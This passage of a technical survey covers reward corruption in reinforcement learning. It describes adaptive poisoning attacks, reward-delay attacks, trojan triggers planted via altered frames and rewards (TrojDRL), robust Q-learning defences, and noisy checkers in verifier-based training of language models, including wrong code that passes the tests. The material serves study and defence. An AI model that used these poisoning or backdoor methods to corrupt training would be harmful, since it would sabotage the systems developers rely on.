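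An attack can use the same budget far more effectively if its changes depend on the agent's action. Xu and colleagues give two principles for this. The policy that is best under the false rewards should have a low true return, and the attacker should not change the rewards for that policy's actions. An agent that learns well will soon take those actions most of the time, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. In Hopper, the attacker can then lower the reward by the full 25 points nearly every time the agent takes any other action, instead of by 0.25 on average.

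Two attacks of this kind have been tested, both based on a policy that the attacker generates at random. The avoidance attack penalizes the agent for acting like the random policy, so the agent learns to avoid certain actions in each state. In a maze with a single route to the exit, avoiding one direction at a crossroads can make the exit unreachable. The imitation attack penalizes the agent for acting differently from the random policy, so the agent learns to wander. It works better than the avoidance attack in an open space, where an agent that avoids one direction can take another route.

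The table shows results on Hopper for SAC and TD3, another method that trains a policy network alongside Q-networks. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502.

| Algorithm and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random steps | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, avoidance | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, imitation | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
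| SAC, random steps | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, avoidance | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, imitation | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Each score is the true return of the best policy the agent found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. This is a strict test of an attack, because a good policy counts even if the agent later loses it. The scores of 159 and below therefore mean that the agent almost never learned to hop. A high score, however, does not show that the agent still had a good policy when training ended.

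SAC withstood the attack better than TD3 when the attacker altered 1% of steps, but its results varied widely between runs, with an average of 2,220 and a reported spread of 1,134. The paper calls this spread a variance, but given its size it is probably a standard deviation. Some runs must have been barely affected while others collapsed. For both algorithms, the imitation attack did less damage with a 2% budget than with a 1% budget, which may also be due to variation between runs.

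The avoidance and imitation attacks usually did more damage than random corruption. The tests covered eight tasks, which also included HalfCheetah, Walker2d and CartPole, and six algorithms, including PPO and two versions of dueling DQN. Their relative effectiveness varied. Avoidance was much more effective against DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, on HalfCheetah, while imitation was more effective against dueling DQN on MountainCar, where a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill.

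Both attacks failed against dueling DQN on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Xu and colleagues suggest that dueling DQN did not meet their assumption that the agent soon finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever rewards it receives and then sticks to it. An agent that keeps trying many different actions will use up the attacker's budget. If this explanation is correct, the attacks failed because dueling DQN learned LunarLander inefficiently, and a designer would not want that kind of robustness.

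Knowing the task helps this kind of attacker. Xu and colleagues found that the avoidance attack usually did much more damage when it penalized the actions of an expert policy instead of those of a random one.

The attack by Xu and Singh is similar but targeted. It subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target policy's action, and it leaves the reward alone when the two match. They bound its cost as follows. Suppose that a learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − p, keeps the average distance between its actions and the best ones below δ, where the largest possible distance is 1. If the largest penalty is Δ, the total change over T steps is at most

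(δ + p) T Δ

With δ at 0.05 and p at 0.01, the attack needs at most 6% of the corruption that a full penalty on every step would require. Xu and Singh report that it steered TD3 and a double dueling DQN close to various target policies, on tasks including MountainCar and HalfCheetah. The bound implies that when designers make an algorithm learn faster, they also reduce the corruption needed to attack it.

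Evidence of an attack may be easiest to find in the rewards from early training, because the attacker has little left to change once the agent complies. In Xu and colleagues' MountainCar runs, agents rarely took the penalized actions after the first few rounds of training. An audit of only recent rewards could therefore miss most of the false ones.

The false rewards in these experiments would also have been easy to spot. The largest permitted change was between 3 and 7 times the range of average rewards per step. In MountainCar every true reward is −1, and the attack could lower it to −3.5, so a range check would have caught the false reward. Xu and colleagues found that smaller changes had less effect, so rejecting or clipping impossible rewards should weaken the attack considerably. But false rewards within the normal range would pass such a check.

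### Why sign flipping is a weak test

An attacker who flips the sign of every reward reverses the ranking of all policies, so the worst policy becomes the best. Researchers have used this attack to test algorithms' robustness, but it violates the second of Xu and colleagues' principles because the attacker has to keep flipping rewards even after the agent has learned the worst policy, or the agent will start to recover.

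Xu and colleagues tested sign flipping on at most 1% of training steps, with no limit on how much the reward could change at each step. The table shows its effect next to that of random corruption.

| Task and algorithm | No attack | Sign flipping | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,157 | 3,482 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,521 | 3,355 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,603 | 7,694 |
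| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 7,463 | 6,622 |

TD3 kept 90% of its clean score on Hopper under sign flipping, but less than 5% under the avoidance attack, when both attacks altered the same number of steps. A designer who tested only sign flipping might conclude that TD3 was robust. Xu and colleagues warn that testing against weak attacks gives a false sense of security.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sign flipping, though. The attacker flips every reward until the budget runs out, so in a run of 600,000 steps only the first 6,000 have false rewards. The changes are also smaller, since flipping a reward of 3.5 changes it by 7 points, compared with 25 for the avoidance attack. Without a cap on the number of corrupted steps, sign flips can defeat an agent completely, as they did in the mazes of Majadas and colleagues once half of the goal rewards changed sign. The results show that sign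 flipping is a poor use of a small budget, so a robustness test with a small budget needs a better attack.

### Rewards that arrive late

An attacker can also do damage by delaying rewards without changing their values. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) consider a robot or self-driving car that computes its rewards from camera images. An attacker who controls the program that schedules these computations can delay a reward so that the agent credits it to the wrong state and action.

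An attacker can corrupt the reward signal by delaying rewards. Experiments on Pong and Breakout tested delays of up to 8 steps against a double DQN with a dueling network. In the most sophisticated version, the attacker reads the agent's memory and uses a second Q-network to decide which stored reward to release. The naive versions release a stored reward at random or delay every reward by the same number of steps.

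Every version of the delay attack prevented the agent from learning. Its score stayed near −21 in Pong, the lowest possible, and near 0 in Breakout. The naive delays were as effective as the learned attack, and raising the maximum delay to 16 steps made hardly any difference. Delays also ruined the performance of agents that had already learned to play but continued to train.

A constant delay is surprisingly harmful. Atari rewards often arrive many steps after the action that earned them, and at γ = 0.99 a further 8 steps reduce a reward's present value by only 8%. The delay may do harm because a DQN receives only the last four frames as input. Eight steps after a point in Pong, those frames may no longer show clearly who won it, so the network could not reliably predict the reward from them. This explanation fits Breakout less well, because the ball should still be on its way back from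 the bricks when the delayed reward arrives.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested a simple defence that uses secure time stamps to detect rewards arriving out of order. The attacker can then only drop rewards or delay them without changing their order. These attacks still kept the Pong agent's score near −20 and the Breakout agent's score far below normal. Under these restrictions, the learned attack did somewhat better than a random one.

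The time stamps failed because they protected only the order of the rewards, and each reward must also be matched to the correct step. Sarkar and colleagues recommend hardware and software that keep states and rewards synchronized. A simpler option might work for DQN because it learns from stored records. It could wait to train on each record until the reward with the matching time stamp arrives. This would correct for delayed rewards but could not restore dropped ones, and Sarkar and colleagues did not test it.

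Targeted delays were harder to achieve. The attacker wanted the agent to stand still in states where a normally trained agent would move. Random and constant delays rarely did better than chance, but the learned attack and a simple rule both succeeded far more often. The rule released the highest stored reward when the agent preferred to stand still and the lowest when it did not.

The naive delay attacks needed no knowledge of the agent, so an ordinary fault in a robot's software could have the same effect.

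### Hidden triggers

The untargeted attacks above make an agent play badly, which its designers will probably notice. A trojan attack instead leaves the agent behaving normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on six Atari games with an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy and a value estimate together, as PPO does.

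The trigger was a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in the corner of the screen. During training, the attacker added it to a small share of the frames and changed the reward at those steps, so that the agent earned 1 for the action the attacker had chosen and −1 for any other. This extreme form of state-dependent corruption worked even when the attacker could not interfere with the agent's actions.

Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for the targeted attacks. Clean frames never contain the patch, so no other training data contradicts what the agent learns about it. When the patch was present, the agents took the attacker's chosen action at least 99% of the time. The table shows the average number of steps Breakout agents lasted before losing a life.

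| Agent | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 613 | 723 |
| Trojan, attacker can also change actions | 660 | 24 |
| Trojan, attacker changes only frames and rewards | 621 | 26 |
| Trojan that causes random actions | 741 | 20 |

Without the trigger, the trojan agents survived at least as long as the normal agent, so their scores did not reveal the trojan. When the trigger was present, they lost a life after about as many steps as the ball takes to return to the paddle.

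Kiourti and colleagues tried defences developed for image classifiers. One defence groups the training examples by how they activate the network's last layer, in the hope that the altered ones form their own group. It failed to detect the trojan, probably because so few examples were altered. Even when altered examples made up 10% of the sample, the method still grouped them with clean ones. Splitting the data into three groups instead of two did separate them, but a defender would not know to do this.

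Another defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards one output, and does not need the training data. It found a pattern close to the real trigger when the trojan forced a single action. It failed when the trojan made the agent act at random, because the trigger did not push the network towards any single output. It also assumes a fixed list of outputs, so it does not apply directly to robots with continuous controls.

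Kiourti and colleagues did not test DQN. Replay might strengthen the effect in DQN, because the agent reuses each false record many times and prioritized replay favours records with surprising rewards. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues warn that an untrusted simulator could plant a hidden trigger, citing *TrojDRL* and 2024 papers by Gong and colleagues and by Rathbun and colleagues.

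### When poisoning cannot succeed

Small enough changes to the rewards cannot change which action is best. Zhang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning eventually learns the best policy, even against an attacker who adapts to the agent, if the largest change to any reward, Δ, is below (1 − γ)g/2. Here γ is the discount factor and g is the smallest gap, over all states, between the values of the best and second-best actions.

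They also give a level above which an attacker can always succeed. Let G be the largest amount by which the best unwanted action beats the target action in any state that the attacker cares about. A fixed set of false rewards can impose the target policy if

Δ > (1 + γ) G / 2

In the row of five squares, the discount factor is 0.9 and the relevant gap is about 0.139 in both formulas. The agent is therefore safe from reward changes below 0.0069, and an attack is possible with changes above 0.132. The formulas do not show whether an attack is possible between these values, but attacks with changes of up to 0.1 succeeded in simulations.

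Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should choose rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. But the guarantee is hard to use in practice because, at γ = 0.99 and with a gap of 1, it covers only changes below 0.005 per step. Even if rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, an attacker can change one by up to 2, 400 times as much.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace this gap between the two levels with a single test for environments known as linear Markov decision processes. These describe each action in each state by a list of numbers, called features. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. An attack counts as successful if the agent follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

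The test looks for false reward weights that make the target action better than every alternative, by some margin, in every state that the target policy visits. The weights must leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged, so that the attacker doesn't have to alter any rewards once the agent complies. They must also not exceed a certain size. Finding the largest margin is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve. Poisoning is possible exactly when this margin is positive.

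The structure of an environment's rewards can make an attack fail. Suppose each action's reward is the value of a single feature multiplied by a weight of 0.6. The feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. If the attacker leaves the target's reward at 0.3, the weight must still be 0.6, so the alternative's reward must stay at 0.6 and the attack fails. The attacker could change both rewards, but would then have to keep changing rewards after the agent started choosing the target action.

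Now suppose there is a second feature, which is 0 for the target action. The target's features are 0.5 and 0, the alternative's are 0.8 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so the rewards are again 0.3 and 0.6. The attacker can change the second weight to −0.5 without changing the target's reward. The alternative's reward falls to 0.18, so the target action becomes the best.

When the test rules out poisoning, a successful attack needs a budget that grows at least in proportion to the length of training. The proof covers only LSVI-UCB, a standard learning method for linear environments, so other algorithms may be less resistant.

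To try the test on more realistic tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to find features that make HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum approximately linear. The attacks were meant to make the agent run backwards, climb the wrong hill and hold the pendulum sideways, respectively. Because training is partly random, the same task produced different features each time, and the test classed some as vulnerable and others as robust. Across 100 sets of each kind per task, attacks achieved their goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

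Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that the test predicts attack success in the original environments. Their experiments do not establish this, because they attacked the learned linear versions, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that perhaps no guarantee carries over to the originals. A designer also could not treat a "robust" result as proof that attacks will fail, since attacks succeeded in about one in ten of the cases the test labelled robust.

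The same task can be vulnerable to poisoning with one set of features and robust with another, which may be the most useful finding for deep agents. An environment resists poisoning when actions share so many features that the attacker cannot make one look worse without affecting the rest. A table of Q-values lacks this protection because each action in each state has its own entry. A large Q-network may be closer to the table than to the linear model, since it can learn separate values for similar actions. Its features also change throughout training, so a result that holds at the start might not hold at the end.

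## Q-learning updates that withstand outliers

Ordinary Q-learning does not limit how far a single reward can move its estimates, so a few extreme false rewards can outweigh thousands of true ones. One defence is to add such a limit without trying to correct the rewards themselves. This requires no confusion matrix, but it works only if most of the rewards are roughly right.

### What fixed clipping bounds

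The simplest way to limit the effect of outliers is to clip rewards, as DQN already does. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, a false reward can change a target by at most 2, whatever number an attacker reports. Suppose the true rewards also lie in this range and a share ε of the observed rewards is false. The expected reward is then wrong by at most 2ε, and the Q-values by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With 1% false rewards and γ = 0.99, the Q-values are wrong by at most 2, on a scale where true values can range from −100 to 100.

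Clipping rewards changes the agent's goal when true rewards exceed the limit. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every nonzero reward exceeds 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often rewards arrive instead of their sum. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes a Double DQN agent trained on clipped rewards that shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership.

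Clipping appears to do little harm on Atari because counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many of the games, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out. Clipping also keeps training stable. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play 57 games, and without clipping the baseline agent's median score fell from about 60% of human performance to almost zero. An agent with Pop-Art, which rescales the targets to have mean 0 and variance 1, scored 110% with clipping and 101% without.

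Pop-Art handles differences in scale between games, but it does not protect against outliers. Dividing all rewards by the same number leaves a false reward of 1,000 a thousand times as large as a true reward of 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an alternative called target compression, which trains the network on squashed values and became the usual choice for unclipped Atari rewards. Squashing shrinks outliers more than ordinary values, but it also biases value estimates when targets are noisy. For example, if the squashing function is a square root and a target is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the average root is 5, which corresponds to a value of 25 instead of the true average of 50.

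### A threshold that rises with experience

A fixed limit can leave a permanent bias when reward noise has heavy tails. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, let the limit rise as the agent gains experience. Their Heavy-DQN replaces a reward with 0 if its size exceeds

(C n)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken this action in similar states, C is a constant the designer tunes, and p is a number above 1 and at most 2 for which the rewards have a finite pth moment. The threshold starts low because one extreme reward would dominate an average over only a few visits. After thousands of visits, the same reward has little effect on the average, so the agent can accept it. Exact states rarely repeat outside small tables, so the program uses a hash function to give similar states the same code and counts visits by code.

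Zhuang and Sui tested this on MountainCar, where every true reward is −1. They added symmetric noise with a tail index of 1.1 and ran each method with the same 24 random seeds. Heavy-DQN quickly found a nearly optimal policy. DQN got stuck in worse policies, both without clipping and with the best fixed clipping range they found, −5 to 5. With the best value of C, 0.015, and p at 1.05, Heavy-DQN's threshold grows from about 1.5 after 100 visits to 13 after 1,000 and 118 after 10,000.

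Bias probably does not explain why fixed clipping failed here. The noise is symmetric and every step has the same true reward, so clipping shrinks the average penalty by the same amount at every step, and reaching the goal quickly remains the best policy. The rising threshold may have helped by encouraging exploration. Until the agent has tried an action about 70 times, the threshold is below 1, so the action seems to carry almost no penalty and looks better than actions the agent has tried more often.

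For the tabular version, Zhuang and Sui prove that regret over T steps grows roughly in proportion to T^(1/p) when T is large, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. When p is 1.1, halving the average regret per step takes about 2,000 times as many steps, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite (p = 2).

### Averages that resist outliers

A learner that stores its rewards can also replace the plain average with one that resists outliers. Suppose an action's true reward is about 1, and one of ten observed rewards is −100:

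0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, −100

| Estimate of the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −9.1 |
| Mean after clipping to between −2 and 2 | 0.7 |
| Trimmed mean, leaving out the lowest and highest | 0.975 |
| Median | 1.0 |

If the false reward were −1,000,000 instead, only the first row would change.

However, these estimates also discard genuine rare rewards. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its mean reward is 1 but its median is 0. No method can avoid this problem entirely. In one environment, the true reward might always be 0 while an attacker reports M with probability ε. In another, nobody interferes and the action gives a true reward of M with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The observed rewards have the same distribution in both, but the true averages differ by εM. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of at most σ, M can be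 about σ/√ε, so the averages can differ by about σ√ε. With σ at 1 and ε at 1%, M is about 10 and the difference is 0.1, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two environments.

### Robust Q-learning step by step

Maity and Mitra, who showed that corrupting 1% of rewards can reverse the best action, built their 2024 algorithm around a trimmed mean. At each iteration, the learner receives a reward and a next state for every action in every state, which a simulator can provide but ordinary play cannot. The attacker knows everything about the environment and the learner's observations, and can replace all the rewards in up to a share ε of the iterations so far. For each action in each state, the algorithm then does the following:

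1. It adds the observed reward to a stored history and splits the history into two halves.
2. It ranks the rewards in the first half to find a low and a high cutoff.
3. It moves any reward in the second half that lies outside the cutoffs to the nearest cutoff, and averages the results.
4. If this average is still implausibly large, it reduces it to a preset limit. The trimmed mean is reliable only with high probability, and the limit contains the damage when it fails.
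5. It uses the result in place of the reward in the usual Q-learning update.

After T iterations, the largest error in any Q-value is, with high probability, at most about

r̄ / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + r̄√ε / (1 − γ)

apart from constants and logarithms, where r̄ is the largest possible size of a true reward. The first term is the error of ordinary learning and shrinks to zero. The second remains however long training lasts, but it depends only on how many rewards are false and not on how extreme they are. Reducing ε from 4% to 1% halves it. The bound also covers true rewards of unlimited size, if r̄ instead stands for a limit on their means and standard deviations.

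When designers know the range of the true rewards, clipping gives a better guarantee than the trimmed mean. Averaging clipped rewards leaves an error proportional to ε, which is ten times smaller than √ε when ε is 1%. The trimmed mean is therefore most useful when true rewards can be very large. Maity and Mitra similarly note that a rule that ignores rewards outside a known range can fail if true rewards have no limit.

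The algorithm requires ε, or an upper limit on it, as an input, and the proof requires ε to be below 1/16. It also needs a lot of data. With ε = 1%, 100 states, four actions, a million iterations and a 1% chance of failure, each action in each state needs about 1,500 stored rewards before the low cutoff even falls below the high one.

### Learning from one action at a time

The next version, from September 2025, learns from ordinary experience, where the agent observes one action at a time. Maity and Mitra now assume that each reward is false with probability ε, independently of the others, although the attacker still chooses the false value. They also assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If λ is the share of steps spent on the least common combination of state and action, the error that remains after long training is at most about

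σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

where σ is a limit on the means and standard deviations of the true rewards. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ), using two environments that the learner cannot tell apart. With 100 states and four equally common actions, λ is 1/400, so the upper bound is 400 times the lower one, apart from constants.

The algorithm treats every reward as 0 until it has enough data for the trimmed mean. In the same example, with a million steps and a 1% chance of failure, this takes about 580,000 steps. A variant lets the threshold for implausible averages grow over time, so it doesn't need known limits on the true rewards. If the true reward for each state and action never varies, a plain median is enough. As long as ε is below one half, most of the stored rewards are correct, so the median eventually recovers the true reward exactly.

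Maity and Mitra tested the algorithm and its variant on small tasks with 10%, 20% or 30% of certain key rewards corrupted. In CliffWalking, the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for stepping into a cliff, and the attacker sometimes replaced the cliff penalty with a reward of up to 100,000. In Taxi, the agent earns 20 points for delivering a passenger, and the attacker sometimes replaced this with a penalty of up to 1,000,000. After 80,000 training episodes, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the robust versions came close to the optimal return, about −13 in CliffWalking. They judged the policies on true rewards.

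But they compared the robust versions only with ordinary Q-learning, and clipping the rewards might have been enough to withstand these attacks. If 30% of cliff penalties become rewards of 100,000, the average reward for stepping off the cliff is +29,930. Clipping rewards to between −100 and 100 would reduce that average to −40, which is much worse than walking around the cliff. In Taxi, clipping to between −20 and 20 would keep the average reward for a delivery at about 8. A harder test would use tasks whose true rewards are occasionally enormous, because clipping would then remove real information.

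### Corrupted states as well as rewards

A faulty sensor can also misreport the next state, which corrupts the other part of the target, γ max Q(s′, a′). *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) presents an algorithm that handles both kinds of error. It freezes the Q-table for a batch of steps and collects the observed rewards and the values of the best next actions for each action in each state. At the end of the batch, it takes a trimmed mean of the rewards and a clipped mean of the next-state values, then updates the table once.

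If ε_R is the probability of a false reward and ε_S that of a false next state, the remaining error is at most about the larger of

σ√ε_R / (1 − γ) and σε_S / (1 − γ)²

The bound no longer contains the factor 1/λ, so when only rewards are corrupted it matches the best possible bound up to constants. The error from false states grows with ε_S instead of its square root because the algorithm uses the known range of next-state values, but it depends more strongly on the discount factor than the error from false rewards does. At γ = 0.99, with 1% of rewards and 1% of states corrupted, the reward term is 10σ and the state term is 100σ, so false states could do more damage than false rewards.

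Removing 1/λ requires that the attacker cannot choose which steps to corrupt. An attacker who could corrupt any 1% of steps could falsify every reward for an action taken in 0.25% of steps, and no average of those rewards would recover the action's true mean reward.

One test used 100 states, 40 actions and a γ of 0.5, with false rewards of about −1,000,000 and random false next states. With 1% of rewards corrupted, ordinary Q-learning's values should be off by about 20,000, although the true values are at most 20. The batch algorithm stayed close to the true values, both in this test and in another with 20% corruption, which is more than the theory covers. The formula for the cutoffs removes a share of at least 12ε from each end, so it only makes sense if ε is below about 4%. The 20% test must have used cutoffs that removed less data than those in the proof.

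The guarantee also requires very long training. With 100 states, four actions taken equally often, γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of failure, it applies only after about 4 billion steps. Like most such bounds, this one is conservative, and the algorithm may work with far less data.

### Learning from stored data

Agents that learn entirely from a fixed set of stored experience cannot revisit a state to check a suspicious reward. In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024) split the data into several parts, train a separate Q-function on each and take the median of their estimates. An extreme reward then affects only one of the Q-functions. A pessimistic version takes a low quantile instead of the median, which also steers the agent away from actions with too little data to estimate reliably.

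When heavy-tailed noise was added to the rewards in standard robot datasets, the median and pessimistic versions both improved on the original learning method, by 30% on data from an expert HalfCheetah agent and by 200% on a set of kitchen tasks. The pessimistic version did better than the median version in almost every case. Averaging the Q-functions did not help, because an average still includes the outliers and each function has less data to learn from.

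The median works here because the noise averages to zero and extreme values are rare. If one reward in ten were −100 throughout the data, every part would contain many false rewards, and all the Q-functions and their median would have roughly the same bias. A trimmed mean of the individual rewards would then work better.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) uses a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss. At each step, the method shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, computes an update there and applies it to the original weights. Xu and Chen tested it on three simulated robots with 30% corruption of observations, actions and rewards. The average score rose from 24.0 to 35.5 for IQL, a common method for learning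 from stored data, but only from 33.8 to 34.7 for RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data. Three of the twelve scores fell, and each was an average of only three runs. None of the tests corrupted rewards alone, so they do not show whether the method helps against false rewards in particular.

### From tables to deep networks

The proofs for robust Q-learning rely on observing many rewards for the same action in the same state. An Atari agent may never see exactly the same four frames twice, so it would have only one reward for most states, and the median of one reward is that reward, even if it is corrupted. Maity and Mitra leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

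Heavy-DQN avoids this problem by grouping similar states, but MountainCar's state is only two numbers, the car's position and speed. A useful grouping of images would have to put frames with the same expected reward together. In a video game, the score display and the ball may take up very few pixels, so a hash of the whole image could easily miss a change in either.

Deep networks can also limit the influence of outliers without counting visits. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* notes that Double DQN clips both the reward and the difference between each target and the current estimate. If this difference is limited to between −1 and 1, an outlier changes the estimate no more than a target that is off by 1. For the ten rewards above, with no future rewards and no reward clipping, the estimate settles at 0.89, compared with −9.1 for the plain average, because at that value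 the upward updates from the nine true rewards balance the downward update from the false one.

This protection has the same weakness as the median. If an action's true reward is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the estimate settles at 0.11 instead of the true average of 1. The protection also works only if the network treats similar states alike, so that their true rewards can outweigh a false one. A large network may instead memorize the false reward, especially since DQN can train on the same stored record several times.

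## Noisy rewards in the training of language models

Research on wrong rewards is now most active in the training of language models. To improve a model's reasoning, developers give it mathematics or programming problems and have a program mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0). This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no human raters, so it can score millions of answers cheaply. Because every reward is 0 or 1, there are no outliers to clip or trim. The only possible error is to mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and checking programs make many such errors.

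A checker makes a false positive error when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative error when it rejects a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, one that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. Tests of computer code also tend to accept wrong solutions, because they try only some of the possible inputs. An automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

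### How one wrong verdict changes an update

Many developers use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that does not need a value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

As in PPO, training favours answers with a positive advantage. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers, two of them correct.

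| Answer | No errors | One wrong answer accepted | One correct answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 1.73 | 1.29 | 2.65 |
| Misjudged | – | 1.29 | −0.38 |
| Wrong and rejected | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

A single false positive makes training reinforce a wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones, which now get less credit.

False positives are more harmful on hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker rejects them all, the rewards are equal and there is no update. If it accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, so the whole update favours a wrong answer. A false negative on an easy question is less harmful. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one, training mostly shifts probability from that answer to the other correct ones.

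### When learning reverses

Suppose the checker makes random errors at fixed rates. A wrong answer then earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a correct answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate. The difference between them, known as Youden's index, is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so the model can learn to prefer correct answers only from this difference. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

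Wang and colleagues also divided by J to compute the two-value surrogate rewards they used on CartPole and Atari. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects the speed of GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

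−η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. At zero there is no systematic change. Above the threshold, noise therefore changes the rate of learning but not its fate, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

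That estimate is too optimistic for late training. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which speeds up learning, but false negatives keep σ from shrinking. By the same equations, the remaining error after t steps then falls as 1/t instead of 1/t², so reducing it 100-fold takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times.

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

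| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold is where the theory predicts, but below it, at a J of −0.1, the model lost almost all of its ability, even though learning should have reversed only slowly. One possible reason is that the software gave a reward of 0 to any answer that exceeded the length limit. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, which would add false negatives and lower J further. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs above the threshold would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

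False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Early training explains this better than late training does. On a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 in the run with only false negatives and 0.68 in the run with only false positives, so the first run should learn more than twice as fast. Rad and colleagues relate the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the run with only false positives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports that false positives did more damage, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A false-negative rate of 10% lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, and a false-positive rate of 10% lowered it to 46.8.

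Noise can also change the final result if training includes a penalty for departing from the original model, a penalty that Rad and colleagues left out of their experiment. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the final accuracy is always lower than with correct rewards, but the difference can be tiny. If a model is right 30% of the time at first and both error rates are 25%, their formula gives a final accuracy of 54% with a penalty coefficient of 1, while with correct rewards accuracy would approach 100%. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy exceeds 99.9% in both cases.

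### The dispute over robustness

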